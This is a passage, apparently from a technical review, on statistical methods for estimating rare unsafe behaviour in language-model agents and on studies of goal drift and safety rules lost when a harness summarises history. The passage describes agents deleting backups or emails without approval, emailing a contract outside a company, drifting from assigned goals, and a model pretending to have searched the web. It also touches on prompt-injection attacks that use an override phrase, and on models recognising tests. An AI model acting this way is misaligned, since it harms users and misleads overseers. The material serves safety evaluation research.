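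By that standard their results are very good, at least for events simple enough to check. Most of these events were the appearance of a chosen word in a short text by GPT-2 Small. For words with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in ten million, in texts of 50 tokens, iterative unalignment needed about 1,100 texts after training, while direct sampling needed about 92 million. Including training, iterative unalignment took 37 minutes on one graphics processor, compared with almost 25 days for direct sampling. The gain was smaller for more complicated events. When three given words had to appear in any order, iterative unalignment used 11 times less compute than direct sampling for the rarest case. For the most common case, which had a probability of 0.7%, it used about 150 times more because of the training.

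Yang and colleagues also ran the random walk of Dorman and colleagues on five of the words, with 1.38 times as much computing time as iterative unalignment. The walk estimated the probabilities of the two more common words well, but it never produced the other three, whose probabilities were below about one in 100,000. Iterative unalignment's estimates were within a factor of 1.6 for all five. However, the walk used the same sequence of tilts for every word, and tuning that sequence might have improved its results. Searching for a word also suits retraining, because raising the probability of one token is easier than reproducing an agent's unintended accidents.

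### Whether weaker agents fail in the same ways

All these methods assume that the altered model's failures cover the original's. An earlier paper, *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018), made the same assumption and could test it thoroughly, on agents that had learned by trial and error to drive a simulated car or keep a simulated humanoid standing. After its full training of about 300,000 episodes, a typical humanoid fell once in 110,000 episodes. Its falls were too rare for anyone to learn a pattern from them, but earlier versions of it had fallen much more often.

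The group trained a neural network on the records of the whole training period. From the starting condition (the shape of the track or the posture of the body) and the stage of training, it predicted the chance $f(s)$ of failure. This is an estimate of the committor at the start of a run. The group then tested the final agent, without altering it, from starting conditions drawn with probability

$$Q(s) = \frac{P(s)\sqrt{f(s)}}{\sum_{s'} P(s')\sqrt{f(s')}}.$$

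The probability of sampling a start, $Q(s)$, is proportional to its natural probability, $P(s)$, times the square root of its predicted failure rate. A start with a predicted failure rate of one in 100 therefore appears ten times as often, relative to its natural frequency, as one with a rate of one in 10,000. With perfect predictions, the square root gives the smallest possible error, because the outcome from any one start still varies. Each run's outcome is weighted by $P(s)/Q(s)$, a single ratio however long the run lasts.

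| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in episodes needed to find one failure (median of five agents) | 198 times | 3,100 times |
| Episodes needed to estimate the rate, direct sampling | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Episodes needed to estimate the rate, guided by the prediction | 750 | 15,000 |

"Estimate" here means getting within a factor of three of the true value in 95% of attempts. The savings are 14-fold and 34-fold. They are much smaller than the savings for finding a failure because an estimate has to cover every important kind of dangerous start.

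These results are good evidence that the weaker agents failed from similar starts. Uesato and colleagues compared the estimates with long direct simulations, which ran to 20 million episodes for the humanoid. If the network had missed a large group of dangerous postures, most estimates would have been too low. The similarity had limits, though. When the researchers repeated the starts that had led to falls during training, one of the five humanoid agents never fell, because it had learned to cope with them. The network still helped with that agent, presumably because it had learned what dangerous postures have in common.

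Research on language-model agents gives more reason to doubt such estimates. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared models before and after training on tasks with many steps. The trained versions were better at recovering from mistakes but not consistently better at choosing the next action. When both versions of one model continued from the same faulty states in coding tasks, the trained version succeeded 38.5% of the time and the untrained one 22.9%. A weaker agent's failures may therefore include many visible errors that a stronger agent would correct, and the stronger agent's remaining failures may more often involve errors that nothing reveals.

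The storage accident is of this second kind, since no error message appears when the summary loses the safety rule. An agent altered to refuse less often might delete backups even with the rule still in its context, whereas the original would delete them because the summary had dropped the rule. Good results on harmful requests, where the failure is a missing refusal, may therefore not carry over to drift.

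### Extrapolating instead of reweighting

A tester can also avoid weights by measuring failures where they are common and projecting the trend to where they are rare. Logit path extrapolation does this with a series of blends between the original model and a less safe version. For each token, the blend's probability is

$$P_\alpha(a \mid h) \propto P(a \mid h)^{\alpha}\;Q(a \mid h)^{1-\alpha},$$

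where $\alpha = 0$ gives the less safe model and $\alpha = 1$ the original. The tester measures the failure rate at several values of $\alpha$, plots its logarithm, fits a straight line and extends the line to $\alpha = 1$. If the rates were 10% at 0.5, 1% at 0.7 and 0.1% at 0.9, the line would give about three in 10,000 for the original.

The method's developers tested it on Qwen 3 4B, a model with four billion parameters, using harmful requests that the model had refused 100 times out of 100. The task was to predict which requests would succeed at least once in 100,000 attempts. The method matched direct sampling with up to 30 times fewer runs, and it beat importance sampling. But the score measured only how well each method ranked the requests, so estimates that were all 100 times too low would have scored just as well. The importance sampling in this comparison also drew from the less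 safe model without tuning how far that model departed from the original.

The straight line is an observed pattern that may not hold elsewhere, and it depends heavily on both versions failing in the same ways. Suppose the original storage agent deletes a backup through ignorance of the rule once in 100,000 runs and through disregard of it once in a million. If the less safe version fails only through disregard, the line will end near one in a million, about one-eleventh of the true total. More samples would make this estimate more precise without correcting the error. Importance sampling would still be right on average, and with enough samples it would eventually reveal the failures through ignorance.

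Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from a small set of prompts to a large one. Each prompt has its own probability of a harmful answer, and with more users the worst prompt among them is likely to be worse. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of prompts with a probability of at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new prompts exceeds $\tau$ is

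$$1 - F(\tau)^n.$$

If one prompt in 1,000 exceeds $\tau$, for example, a set of 3,000 prompts has a 95% chance of including at least one. A small test set can't show $F$ beyond its worst prompt. Jones and colleagues estimate the rest with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three known families of curves, so the worst prompts in a small set can indicate how bad the worst prompts in a larger one will be.

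Jones and colleagues used the probability of one particular harmful answer, written in advance, because measuring the probability of harm for every test prompt would have taken too much computation. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* proposes importance sampling instead. In its test, estimates for 30% of the 7,725 reworded requests accurately predicted the worst cases among the other 70%. This forecast was easy because the second set was little more than twice as large as the first, and the split was apparently random, so nearly every request in the second set had close relatives in the first. Forecasting from a few thousand test prompts to millions of users' prompts is a much longer extrapolation.

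### How weights behave over long runs

For agents, the most serious obstacle to importance sampling is the length of the run. The two models will differ in many ways unrelated to the harm. The altered storage agent may name its log files differently or list folders in another order, and each such difference multiplies the weight by a ratio above or below 1. Over a long run, these irrelevant ratios can affect the weight far more than the relevant ones.

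Suppose the irrelevant ratios vary independently from step to step, with mean 1 and standard deviation $d$. After $T$ steps, the tester needs $(1+d^2)^T$ times as many harmful runs as with equal weights.

| Typical deviation of the ratio at each step | 10 steps | 188 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 6.5 | 21,000 |
| 30% | 2.4 | 11 million | 3 × 10³⁷ |

One step of an agent's run may contain hundreds of tokens, so two models must be almost identical in everything except their harmful behaviour to keep the deviation to even 10% per step.

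The ratios can be very large for real agents. On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks for agents that type commands, Zhu and colleagues summed the logarithm of the trained model's probability divided by the untrained model's over whole runs. For the trained model's successful runs, the total reached about 228. They report the same quantity elsewhere in nats (natural-logarithm units), so the trained model was about $e^{228}$, or $10^{99}$, times as likely to produce such a run. If a tester sampled from the trained model to estimate how often the untrained one succeeds, a typical successful run would have a weight of about $10^{-99}$.

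The untrained model does succeed on some tasks, so an estimate near $10^{-99}$ would be far too low. On its own successful runs the total was only about 26 nats, which corresponds to a weight of $5\times10^{-12}$. Runs like these would therefore have about $10^{88}$ times the weight of those in the sample, but the trained model would almost never produce one. Differences in length don't explain the gap, which was still 186 nats among pairs of runs on the same task with similar numbers of tokens. On a second benchmark, for tool use, the gap was 806 nats.

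These two models were an original and a version of it trained to complete tasks, with only a weak penalty for departing from the original, rather than a safe model and an unsafe one. A version built for importance sampling would stay much closer to the original. With iterative unalignment, estimating the probability of equally rare words took about 350 texts at a length of 10 tokens, 255 at 30 and 1,100 at 50, so the method showed no sign of collapsing as the texts got longer. But 50 tokens may be less than a single step of an agent's run. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* gives the formula for conversations with several turns, in which a second model plays the user, but its experiments cover only single answers from models that don't write out their reasoning first.

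A tester could limit how much the weights vary by using the altered model at only a few steps and the original everywhere else, because the ratio is 1 wherever the original chooses the action. In the storage job, altering only steps 140 and 188 would mean multiplying together two ratios instead of 188. But the tester would have to know in advance which steps matter, and altering only those two would miss accidents that begin at other steps.

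## Searching the tree of an agent's possible actions

A tester who runs an agent several times mostly sees its common behaviour. Lin, Suri and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* that testers should search an agent's possible runs systematically instead of drawing them at random. Their program, BOA, explores what an agent could do from one prompt, calculates the probability of each run and uses a judge to identify the unsafe ones. They built it for agents that call tools over several turns, whereas the language-model experiments described so far produced single texts.

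Many safety benchmarks run each task once with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most probable token. Deployed agents usually draw tokens at random, so the greedy run may be one that users seldom see. Lin and colleagues consider a handful of random runs little better, since they too will usually miss rare harm. A search can avoid repeating runs and put more effort into branches that look dangerous. In principle, it either finds an unsafe run and its probability or shows that every run above a chosen probability is safe.

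### A tree within each turn and a tree across turns

A turn is everything the agent writes before a tool or a user responds. It can be hundreds of tokens long, and calling the judge after every token would use up the available time before the agent had called any tool. BOA therefore branches only once every four tokens, with up to ten continuations at each branching point. Lin and colleagues call each group of four tokens a chunk.

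Near the start of a turn, the program explores many branches. Later in the turn, it prioritises those that seem most likely to end badly. To score a branch, it has the model write five 100-token continuations and averages the judge's verdicts on them. The average is a rough estimate of one minus the committor. If the committor is 5%, all five continuations will be safe about three times in four, so the scores are of little help in choosing branches until harm is already fairly likely.

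The second tree links whole turns. When a turn ends in a tool call, the program executes the call in a test environment, adds the response to the history and starts a new tree of chunks. It searches the turns breadth-first, finishing all the second turns before starting any third turn. This order severely limits the search on long jobs. If two versions of every turn survived, ten turns would produce 1,024 runs, and the 188 steps of the storage job would produce about $4\times10^{56}$.

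### The likelihood cut-off and the safety score

BOA limits the search by dropping improbable runs. A fixed cut-off would eventually exclude every long run, however ordinary, because each additional token lowers a run's probability. Lin and colleagues use a cut-off that shrinks with length. For a run of $n$ tokens it is

$$\tau(n) = \epsilon\, L_n, \qquad L_n = \mathrm{E}\big[P(\text{first } n \text{ tokens})\big].$$

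The average is over the runs of at least $n$ tokens that the agent would ordinarily produce, and the user chooses the small number $\epsilon$. The safety score is then the safe share of the probability above the cut-off:

$$S = \frac{\displaystyle\sum_{\text{safe runs above the cut-off}} P(\text{run})}{\displaystyle\sum_{\text{all runs above the cut-off}} P(\text{run})}.$$

Suppose three runs pass the cut-off, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, and only the last is unsafe. The score is 0.8, although the three runs have a combined probability of only 0.1.

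### What the search found and what it cost

Lin and colleagues tested four open models, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, on 72 prompts from Agent-SafetyBench, a collection of tasks in which an agent might act unsafely. Each prompt had a limit of 600 seconds on Nvidia H100 processors. The group chose the prompts by their greedy results, so that all four models had passed some, all four had failed others, and the models disagreed on the rest. The average scores therefore describe this selection and not the whole benchmark. (The numbers of prompts that the group gives for each risk category add up to 48, not 72.)

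BOA still found unsafe runs on prompts that every model had passed under greedy decoding. Llama-3.1-70B did well on them but averaged 0.88 instead of 1. Across all the prompts, the highest averages were 0.53 for Qwen2.5-32B and 0.52 for Llama-3.1-70B.

The group also used the score to compare attacks and defences in seven cases of prompt injection, where a tool's output contains hostile instructions. Telling the agent to distrust such instructions raised the score of Qwen2.5-14B from 0.423 to 0.925. Deleting the phrase that ordered the agent to ignore its previous instructions strengthened the attack and lowered the same model's score to 0.086. Lin and colleagues suggest that safety training has taught models to recognise the phrase.

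The average search took between 122 and 358 seconds per prompt, and the searches for all four models took about 16 hours in total. The search generated 1,100 tokens per prompt for Llama-3.1-70B but 92,900 for Llama-3.1-8B, whose many invalid tool calls and retries made the tree grow. For most of the models, the group estimates that a search uses as much compute as 10 to 20 ordinary runs.

These results show that a single greedy run can miss unsafe behaviour. Lin and colleagues also say BOA finds unsafe runs that sampled tests miss, but their results section compares it only with greedy decoding. Ordinary sampling might have done well too. If a score of 0.88 meant a 12% chance of an unsafe run, 15 random runs would have about an 85% chance of including at least one, using similar compute. A search might be more useful for much rarer failures, but the results don't include the probabilities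 of the unsafe runs BOA found.

### Whether the score is a probability

Lin and colleagues describe the safety score as the probability that the agent behaves safely, restricted to runs above the cut-off. The score would be close to the overall probability of safe behaviour if those runs accounted for nearly all of the agent's probability. This is unlikely for long runs, because $L_n$ is an average that gives the most weight to the most probable runs, and a typical run is far less probable.

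A simple model shows the size of the problem. Suppose that at every token the agent chooses between two options with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. Then $L_n = (0.9^2 + 0.1^2)^n = 0.82^n$, but a typical run of $n$ tokens has a probability of about $0.72^n$. With $\epsilon$ set to one in 1,000, the runs above the cut-off carry the following share of the total probability:

| Tokens in the run | Share of probability above the cut-off |
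|---|---|
| 10 | 99% |
| 100 | 21% |
| 200 | 1.7% |
| 1,000 | one ten-billionth |

Real models give many of their tokens a probability close to 1, so the lengths in the table correspond to longer real texts. Lin and colleagues do not report their $\epsilon$, so readers cannot calculate how much of the probability their searches covered. A smaller $\epsilon$ only moves the problem to longer texts, because the gap between $L_n$ and a typical run's probability grows exponentially with length.

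Runs below the cut-off may account for most of the probability of failure. An agent can delete the same backup after a huge number of different sequences of commands and comments, each very improbable. If a billion such runs each had a probability of $10^{-12}$, the agent would delete the backup on average in one run in 1,000. A search with a cut-off above $10^{-12}$ would find none of these runs, while 5,000 random runs would include about five. The expected number of failures in a random sample depends only on the number of runs sampled and the total probability of failure.

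It is also unclear which score the group reported. The formula weights each run by its probability, but the experiments section defines the score as the fraction of explored runs that the judge labels safe. The two could differ greatly because the search targets unsafe runs. If it found one safe run with probability 0.9 and nine unsafe runs with probability 0.01 each, the weighted score would be 0.91 and the simple fraction would be 0.1. With either score, comparisons between models could also be misleading if the search covered very different shares of their possible runs, which may have happened, judging by the token counts.

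The judge is another source of error. BOA favours branches that the judge rates as dangerous, so it will tend to collect the judge's false alarms along with real failures. The group removed prompts on which the judge was unreliable, but it tested the judge only on greedy outputs, whereas the search is meant to find unusual ones.

A tester could draw a sounder conclusion from the same search. Let $U$ be the total probability of the distinct unsafe runs found and $V$ that of the safe ones. If the judge is right and the tool responses really are fixed, the failure probability $p$ must satisfy

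$$U \le p \le 1 - V.$$

With $U = 0.001$ and $V = 0.02$, the safety score is 0.95, but the true failure rate could be anything from 0.1% to 98%. To show that failures occur less than once in a million runs, the search would have to visit safe runs with a total probability above 0.999999. That may be possible for very short outputs, but not for an agent that works for hours. For long jobs, BOA is better for finding examples of failures than for estimating their rate.

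### Choosing which randomness to sample

BOA varies the agent's outputs but treats each tool response as fixed once the agent has made its call. In the storage job, the disk would then either always or never fill up at step 171 after the same history. If the fixed responses were harmless, even a complete search would miss the accident. The path ensemble therefore depends partly on what the tester chooses to vary, and other groups have chosen differently.

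#### Random prompts

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) varies the prompt instead. For ten open models, it uses greedy decoding, so each prompt has exactly one response. Its method, RARETRAP, turns 200 random numbers into a 40-token prompt using the vocabulary of a second model, the surrogate. It then estimates how often such prompts trigger a wasteful response, such as one of at least 20,000 tokens.

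The estimate comes from subset simulation, an engineering method that works much like adaptive multilevel splitting. At each stage, the program keeps the 100 prompts out of 1,000 with the longest responses and slightly changes the random numbers behind them to make 900 more. Each completed stage reaches responses about a tenth as probable as the last. If the program finishes $m-1$ stages and $n$ of the final 1,000 responses reach the target length, the estimate is

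$$\hat p = 0.1^{\,m-1}\,\frac{n}{1000}.$$

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, RARETRAP used 3,700 evaluations to estimate the probability of a 20,000-token response at about one in 3,000. The same number of direct samples would have produced about one such response. The commercial models used random decoding, so their estimates combine two sources of randomness. On open models, the average of five RARETRAP runs agreed with direct sampling in four cases common enough to check.

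The measured rate depends heavily on the surrogate. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B produced an overlong response to 54.5% of prompts made with its own vocabulary but to only 0.93% of those made with the vocabulary of Qwen3-0.6B. Both figures can be correct because they refer to different sets of prompts. Eshra and colleagues say that their results are reference measures for comparing models, not estimates of how common a behaviour is in deployment.

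#### Real conversations

OpenAI's deployment simulation (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*) takes real users' conversations with an earlier model, keeps everything up to a randomly chosen user message, and has a new model write the next response. Graders then count several kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations and, after each release, compared their forecasts with the new model's real traffic.

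The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. They predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of the 13 comparable categories with large changes, compared with 7 of 13 for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, however, they were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. The worst forecast was for how often the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched the web. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, and the real rate was 35.2.

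Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments. If the simulation had matched the real environment perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is a reason to doubt any failure rate that, like BOA's score, depends on one fixed set of tool responses.

In a harder test, Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees working with the coding agent Codex. A second model simulated the tool responses, with access to the original responses, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool calls and read-only network services. Another model then tried to tell the real final turn from the simulated one. It mistook the simulation for the real turn 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

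Realistic starting points also make it harder for a model to recognise a test and behave differently. When the group asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled at least 98.9% of the conversations from each traditional evaluation as tests, but only 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones.

Deployment simulation still samples directly, so it needs many samples to find rare failures. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure occurring once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. The chance is about 10%. They suggest sampling dangerous conversations more often and correcting for this afterwards. Deployment simulation also regenerates only one turn, so it can't show drift that the new model would cause over many turns.

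#### Mixtures of ordinary and hostile users

Another option is to assume a mix of users explicitly. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of a policy violation per conversation turn when a chosen fraction of users is hostile. It uses subset simulation, with a score based on a safety model's internal representations. For hostile fractions of at least one in 1,000, its estimates differed from the reference values by an average of 2.6%, although the reference values were themselves uncertain by about 28%. The developer still has to decide what fraction is realistic, and if ordinary users almost never cause violations, doubling the fraction will roughly double the estimated probability.

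#### Adaptive questioning

BLOOM-WILT gives up the probability in order to find examples quickly. In this system, which Skapars and Manino (2026), in *BLOOM-WILT*, describe, one model plays the user in a three-turn conversation and revises its strategy according to how earlier conversations scored. The system also changes how the tested model draws its tokens. It combines the model's ordinary probabilities $P$ with its probabilities $P_s$ under an instruction to misbehave:

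$$Q(a \mid h) \propto P(a \mid h)\;P_s(a \mid h)^{\beta},$$

where a larger $\beta$ pushes harder towards the behaviour.

Skapars and Manino tested the method on four small models and eight behaviours, and it beat the unmodified system in 30 of the 32 combinations. For encouragement of self-harm by Qwen3.5-4B, a judge's average rating of the behaviour's severity rose from 51% to 100%. These percentages are not failure rates. In a separate test with one reply per message, it took between 11 and 898 ordinary samples to match the score of a single reply drawn from the changed probabilities. Two behaviours of the same model started with similar gaps in score but needed 63 and 898 samples, so the scores are a poor guide to frequency.

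Importance sampling could in principle correct for the altered probabilities, but not in the current system, because it blocks some improbable tokens altogether, scores several attempts and chooses among them, and adapts the user's messages without reference to any specified population of users. Skapars and Manino also found that when ordinary sampling eventually produced high-scoring replies, these were no more likely under the altered probabilities than earlier, lower-scoring ones. The alteration evidently makes some kinds of failure more likely but not others, and the same weakness makes estimates from less safe models unreliable.

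### Sampling complete agent runs in stages

No published study appears to have applied splitting or transition path sampling to unsafe events in complete runs of tool-using agents. The splitting methods for language models work on single texts or conversation turns. So does the method in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, which searches a model's internal activity. The closest work on complete runs measures agents' success at tasks, not the harm they do.

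In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) divided ten tasks, including debugging a program and following clues through a series of folders, into two to eight milestones each. For each milestone after the first, they started 100 attempts from randomly chosen runs that had reached the previous one. They multiplied the milestones' success rates to estimate the success rate for the whole task, as in forward flux sampling, and compared this estimate with 100 complete runs of each task.

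The estimates were good when a complete run counted as a success only if the agent passed every milestone in order, with just one of the ten true rates falling outside its confidence interval. Seven fell outside when only the final answer mattered, and the estimates were consistently too low. For the task with the folders, the estimate was 39%, but agents reached the right answer in 79% of complete runs, often without submitting all the intermediate answers correctly.

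These milestones broke the rule that every successful run must cross all the interfaces. A safety test with the same mistake would miss accidents that skip an expected stage. The experiment is also a weak test of rare-event sampling, because the agents succeeded in at least a quarter of complete runs on nine of the ten tasks. Højmark and colleagues suggest weighted ensemble sampling for future work, since it does not require a fixed sequence of milestones.

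Milestones can also provide evidence when the agent fails every test. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) reanalyse a published test in which agents started from prepared states and failed all ten attempts at each of four milestones of a dangerous task. They calculate how many attempts, each a try at one milestone, a deployed agent could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The limit is 185 if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if it keeps the milestones it has already passed. Both limits come from the same 40 failed attempts, so the safety claim depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails.

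Both figures depend on the assumption that, whatever has happened before, an agent is never more likely to succeed in deployment than from the prepared states. A hidden common cause could make this false. Suppose that something makes the agent succeed at every milestone in 1% of deployments, and that it fails at every milestone in the rest. Testing two milestones separately would give a success rate of 1% for each. Multiplying these gives 0.01%, but the agent would actually succeed at both in 1% of deployments. For the storage agent, a summary that has lost the safety rule could be such a cause, because it affects every later decision about a backup.

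*SafetyDrift* (2026) models complete runs as a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the current one. It reduces each point in a run to a risk level based on the data the agent has seen, the power of its tools and whether its actions are reversible. A version of the committor recursion that a computer can solve exactly then gives the probability of eventually reaching a violation from each level. The calculation takes little compute because it ignores everything else in the history. Two storage agents at the same risk level would therefore have the same predicted chance of an accident, even if only one still had the safety rule in its summary.

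## Long runs in which agents lose a goal or a safety rule

A sampler looking for the storage accident would need an order parameter that distinguishes agents whose summaries still contain the safety rule from agents whose summaries have lost it. During the transition, the rule first stops affecting what the agent does, and then, perhaps a hundred harmless steps later, the agent has an opportunity to break it.

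Several groups have studied agents that drift so often that researchers can count the cases without special sampling. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of drift. In commitment drift, the goal is missing from the text the model later reads. In binding drift, the goal is still in the text, but the model no longer connects it with the thing it is about. A program can fairly easily check whether a rule is in the text, but it can't easily tell whether the model is applying it.

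### Departures from an assigned goal

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. They gave each agent one goal, such as low carbon emissions, then sent it news and emails over 30 trading quarters that favoured another, such as profit. None of the messages told it to change its goal. No stock served both goals, so the group could measure drift from the agent's trades without relying on its stated motives.

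Let $\phi_b$ be the share of its available money that an agent puts into the right stocks when nobody presses it, and $\phi_e$ the share under pressure. The drift score is

$$\text{drift} = \max(0,\; \phi_b - \phi_e),$$

so a fall from 80% to 60% gives 0.2. A separate score covers drift through inaction, when an agent keeps stocks that it should have sold.

The group tested four models from 2024, with 20 runs in each setting. When the instructions simply stated the goal, average drift was between 0.51 and 0.93 for agents told to seek profit and between 0.25 and 0.37 for agents told to cut emissions. Telling the agent that this was its only goal reduced drift significantly in every case. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting.

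Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models. The earlier score added up purchases over the whole run, so an agent that had returned to its goal still looked as if it were drifting. They replaced it with a score for the current quarter,

$$\text{drift}_t = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{B_{\text{right}} - B_{\text{wrong}}}{B_{\text{total}}},$$

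where $B_{\text{right}}$ and $B_{\text{wrong}}$ are the amounts invested in stocks that serve and oppose the goal. The score returns to zero when the agent recovers. This makes it more suitable as an order parameter, since a program shouldn't spend copies on runs that have already recovered.

Under the original pressure, the newer models showed almost no drift in 30 quarters. The group then had them take over from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had drifted over 30 quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further from the goal. The reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but had trouble getting back to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to it consistently. Most models varied a lot from run to run.

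Some of these models had a high committor (probability of going on to drift) in a state they had not been seen to reach on their own. The overall probability of drift also depends on how often they would reach such a state, and ten runs per model are too few to estimate this well. Ten clean runs are compatible with a drift rate of up to 26%. All the takeovers under pressure began from the same GPT-4o-mini run, so another history might have given different results. Results from a second environment, where agents decided the order of patients in an emergency room, suggest that the effect of an inherited history depends heavily on the environment.

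Menon and colleagues tested which instructions models obey when the system prompt and the user disagree, and found that the results predicted drift poorly. Qwen3-235B was among the better models on that test, yet it readily continued GPT-4o-mini's drift.

### Rules lost when the harness shortens the history

In the storage example, a summary reduces the rule about backups to a vague warning. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) measured how often this kind of loss leads to a violation. Each of nine tasks has a rule, a long stretch of harmless work and a final request that the agent can't fulfil without breaking the rule. A program checks the agent's last tool call for the forbidden effect, so the violation rates don't depend on a judge model. Seven models ran every task three times under each of seven conditions, for a total of 1,323 runs.

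No model broke a rule when the full history was available. After the harness summarised the history once, 30% of runs ended in a violation. The rate ranged from zero for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K2.5.

Chen also tested whether the violations came from losing the rule or from the length of the history. GLM-5.1 never broke the rule in an unshortened history of 5,900 tokens. It broke the rule in 60% of runs when Chen gave it a summary without the rule, and in none when Chen put the rule back into the same summary.

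Whether agents broke the rules depended more on which model wrote the summary than on which model acted on it. Agents built on three different models broke the rules in 7% to 13% of runs when GLM-5.1 wrote the summaries, and in 33% to 93% when DeepSeek or Claude did. GLM-5.1, which had seemed immune, broke the rules in 53% of runs when it worked from DeepSeek's summaries. Each combination had only 15 runs, but the differences are large, and they support treating a failure rate as a property of the agent and harness together.

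When Chen cut the word limit for summaries from 300 to 15, the share that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and the violation rate rose from 7% to 28%. Repeated summarising also raised the violation rate, which was 78% after four rounds. This matters for agents that work for hours, because their harness may summarise the history many times.

The risk also depended on the kind of rule. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for company-specific rules, such as a spending limit, but by only six for norms that models often follow without being told, such as protecting secret keys. A harness can prevent most of these violations by copying the rules word for word into the context after every summary. That took about 47 tokens and brought violations back to zero.

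Every run in the condition that produced the 30% figure included a severe summary followed by a request to do the forbidden thing. Either could be rare among the possible runs of a real job, so 30% is not an estimate for ordinary use.

### Rules that the agent overlooks in its full history

An agent can also break a rule that is still in its history. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to clean an inbox and to get approval before deleting anything. The agent follows both instructions at first. After many turns of other work, the user asks it to resume cleaning, and it deletes emails without asking. GHOST stands for Governance Hazard from Overlooked Safety Constraints across Turns.

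The group built 103 scenarios and ran each in four versions, with a short or long history and with or without the user restating the safety rule when resuming the task. GPT-5.5 completed the task unsafely in 12.4% of runs with a long history and no reminder, compared with 1.0% in the other three versions. Neither a long history nor a missing reminder raised the rate by itself. The long histories had only about 6,000 tokens, far fewer than an agent can accumulate in hours of work.

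Shen and colleagues count a GHOST event when an agent with a long history completes a task safely with the reminder but unsafely without it. For GPT-5.5, this happened in 11.5% of 515 matched pairs of runs. Rates for the other six models ranged from 6.8% for Kimi K2.6 to 27.8% for Qwen3.5-4B, a much smaller model.

They also show how a small risk can accumulate. If the agent has at least a chance $\epsilon$ of breaking the rule at every opportunity, whatever has happened safely before, then after $n$ opportunities

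$$P(\text{at least one violation}) \ge 1-(1-\epsilon)^n.$$

If an agent has a one in 1,000 chance of breaking a rule each time it could do so, it has a 63% chance of breaking the rule at least once in 1,000 opportunities. The number of opportunities, $n$, may be far smaller than the number of steps in the run.

The condition requires $\epsilon$ to hold for every safe history, not just on average. Suppose 12% of histories cause the agent to overlook the rule every time and the other 88% never do. Putting the average of 12% into the formula would give a 72% chance of a violation after ten opportunities, but the true chance would still be 12%. The experiment measures an average over runs that each resume a task once, so it can't show how the risk grows over a longer job.

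### One run, step by step

Chen opens with a run in which an assistant emails a contract to someone outside the company. The table compares three possible order parameters over the course of that run. Nobody recorded all three during the run, so the entries are inferred from how each parameter works.

| Step | Harm score | Rules still in context | Model's internal state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent's memory contains a rule never to email anyone outside the company | Zero | 1 | Probably reflects the rule |
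| 2. The user asks it to send a contract to an outside lawyer, and it refuses and sends it to a colleague | Low, perhaps raised by the request | 1 | Probably reveals the plan to send it internally |
| 3. It reads files and calls tools for several thousand tokens | Zero | 1 | Unknown |
| 4. The harness writes a summary without the rule | Zero | 0 | No trace of the rule once the model reads the summary |
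| 5. The user repeats the request, and the agent sends the contract to the lawyer | Maximum | 0 | Probably reveals the plan just before the email goes out |

The harm score would be useless for choosing which runs to copy, because it stays near zero until the email goes out, and its only earlier rise might come at step 2, when the agent is obeying the rule. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same difficulty for monitoring, since drift emerges gradually from actions that each look plausible. A score based on the agent's words could be even worse. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) describes a run in which the agent refused to delete a patient's record, then repeatedly read the database and finally wrote code to remove the record. The study shows that an early refusal may not last, though it had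 only four tasks and at most ten turns per run.

The count of rules changes at the right step. Three judge models examined 81 of Chen's runs after the summary, and by majority vote the rule had survived in 18 and disappeared in 63. None of the 18 ended in a violation, compared with 40% of the 63. Given that the forbidden request will come, the committor just before the summary is therefore about

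$$\frac{63}{81}\times 0.40 + \frac{18}{81}\times 0 \approx 0.31,$$

and just after it either 0.40 or close to zero. This is the committor recursion with measured values. The rise from 0.31 to 0.40 is small only because these summaries usually dropped the rule. If a harness dropped it once in 1,000 summaries and there were no other route to a violation, the committor would rise from 0.0004 to 0.40 in one step, and the count would mark that step exactly.

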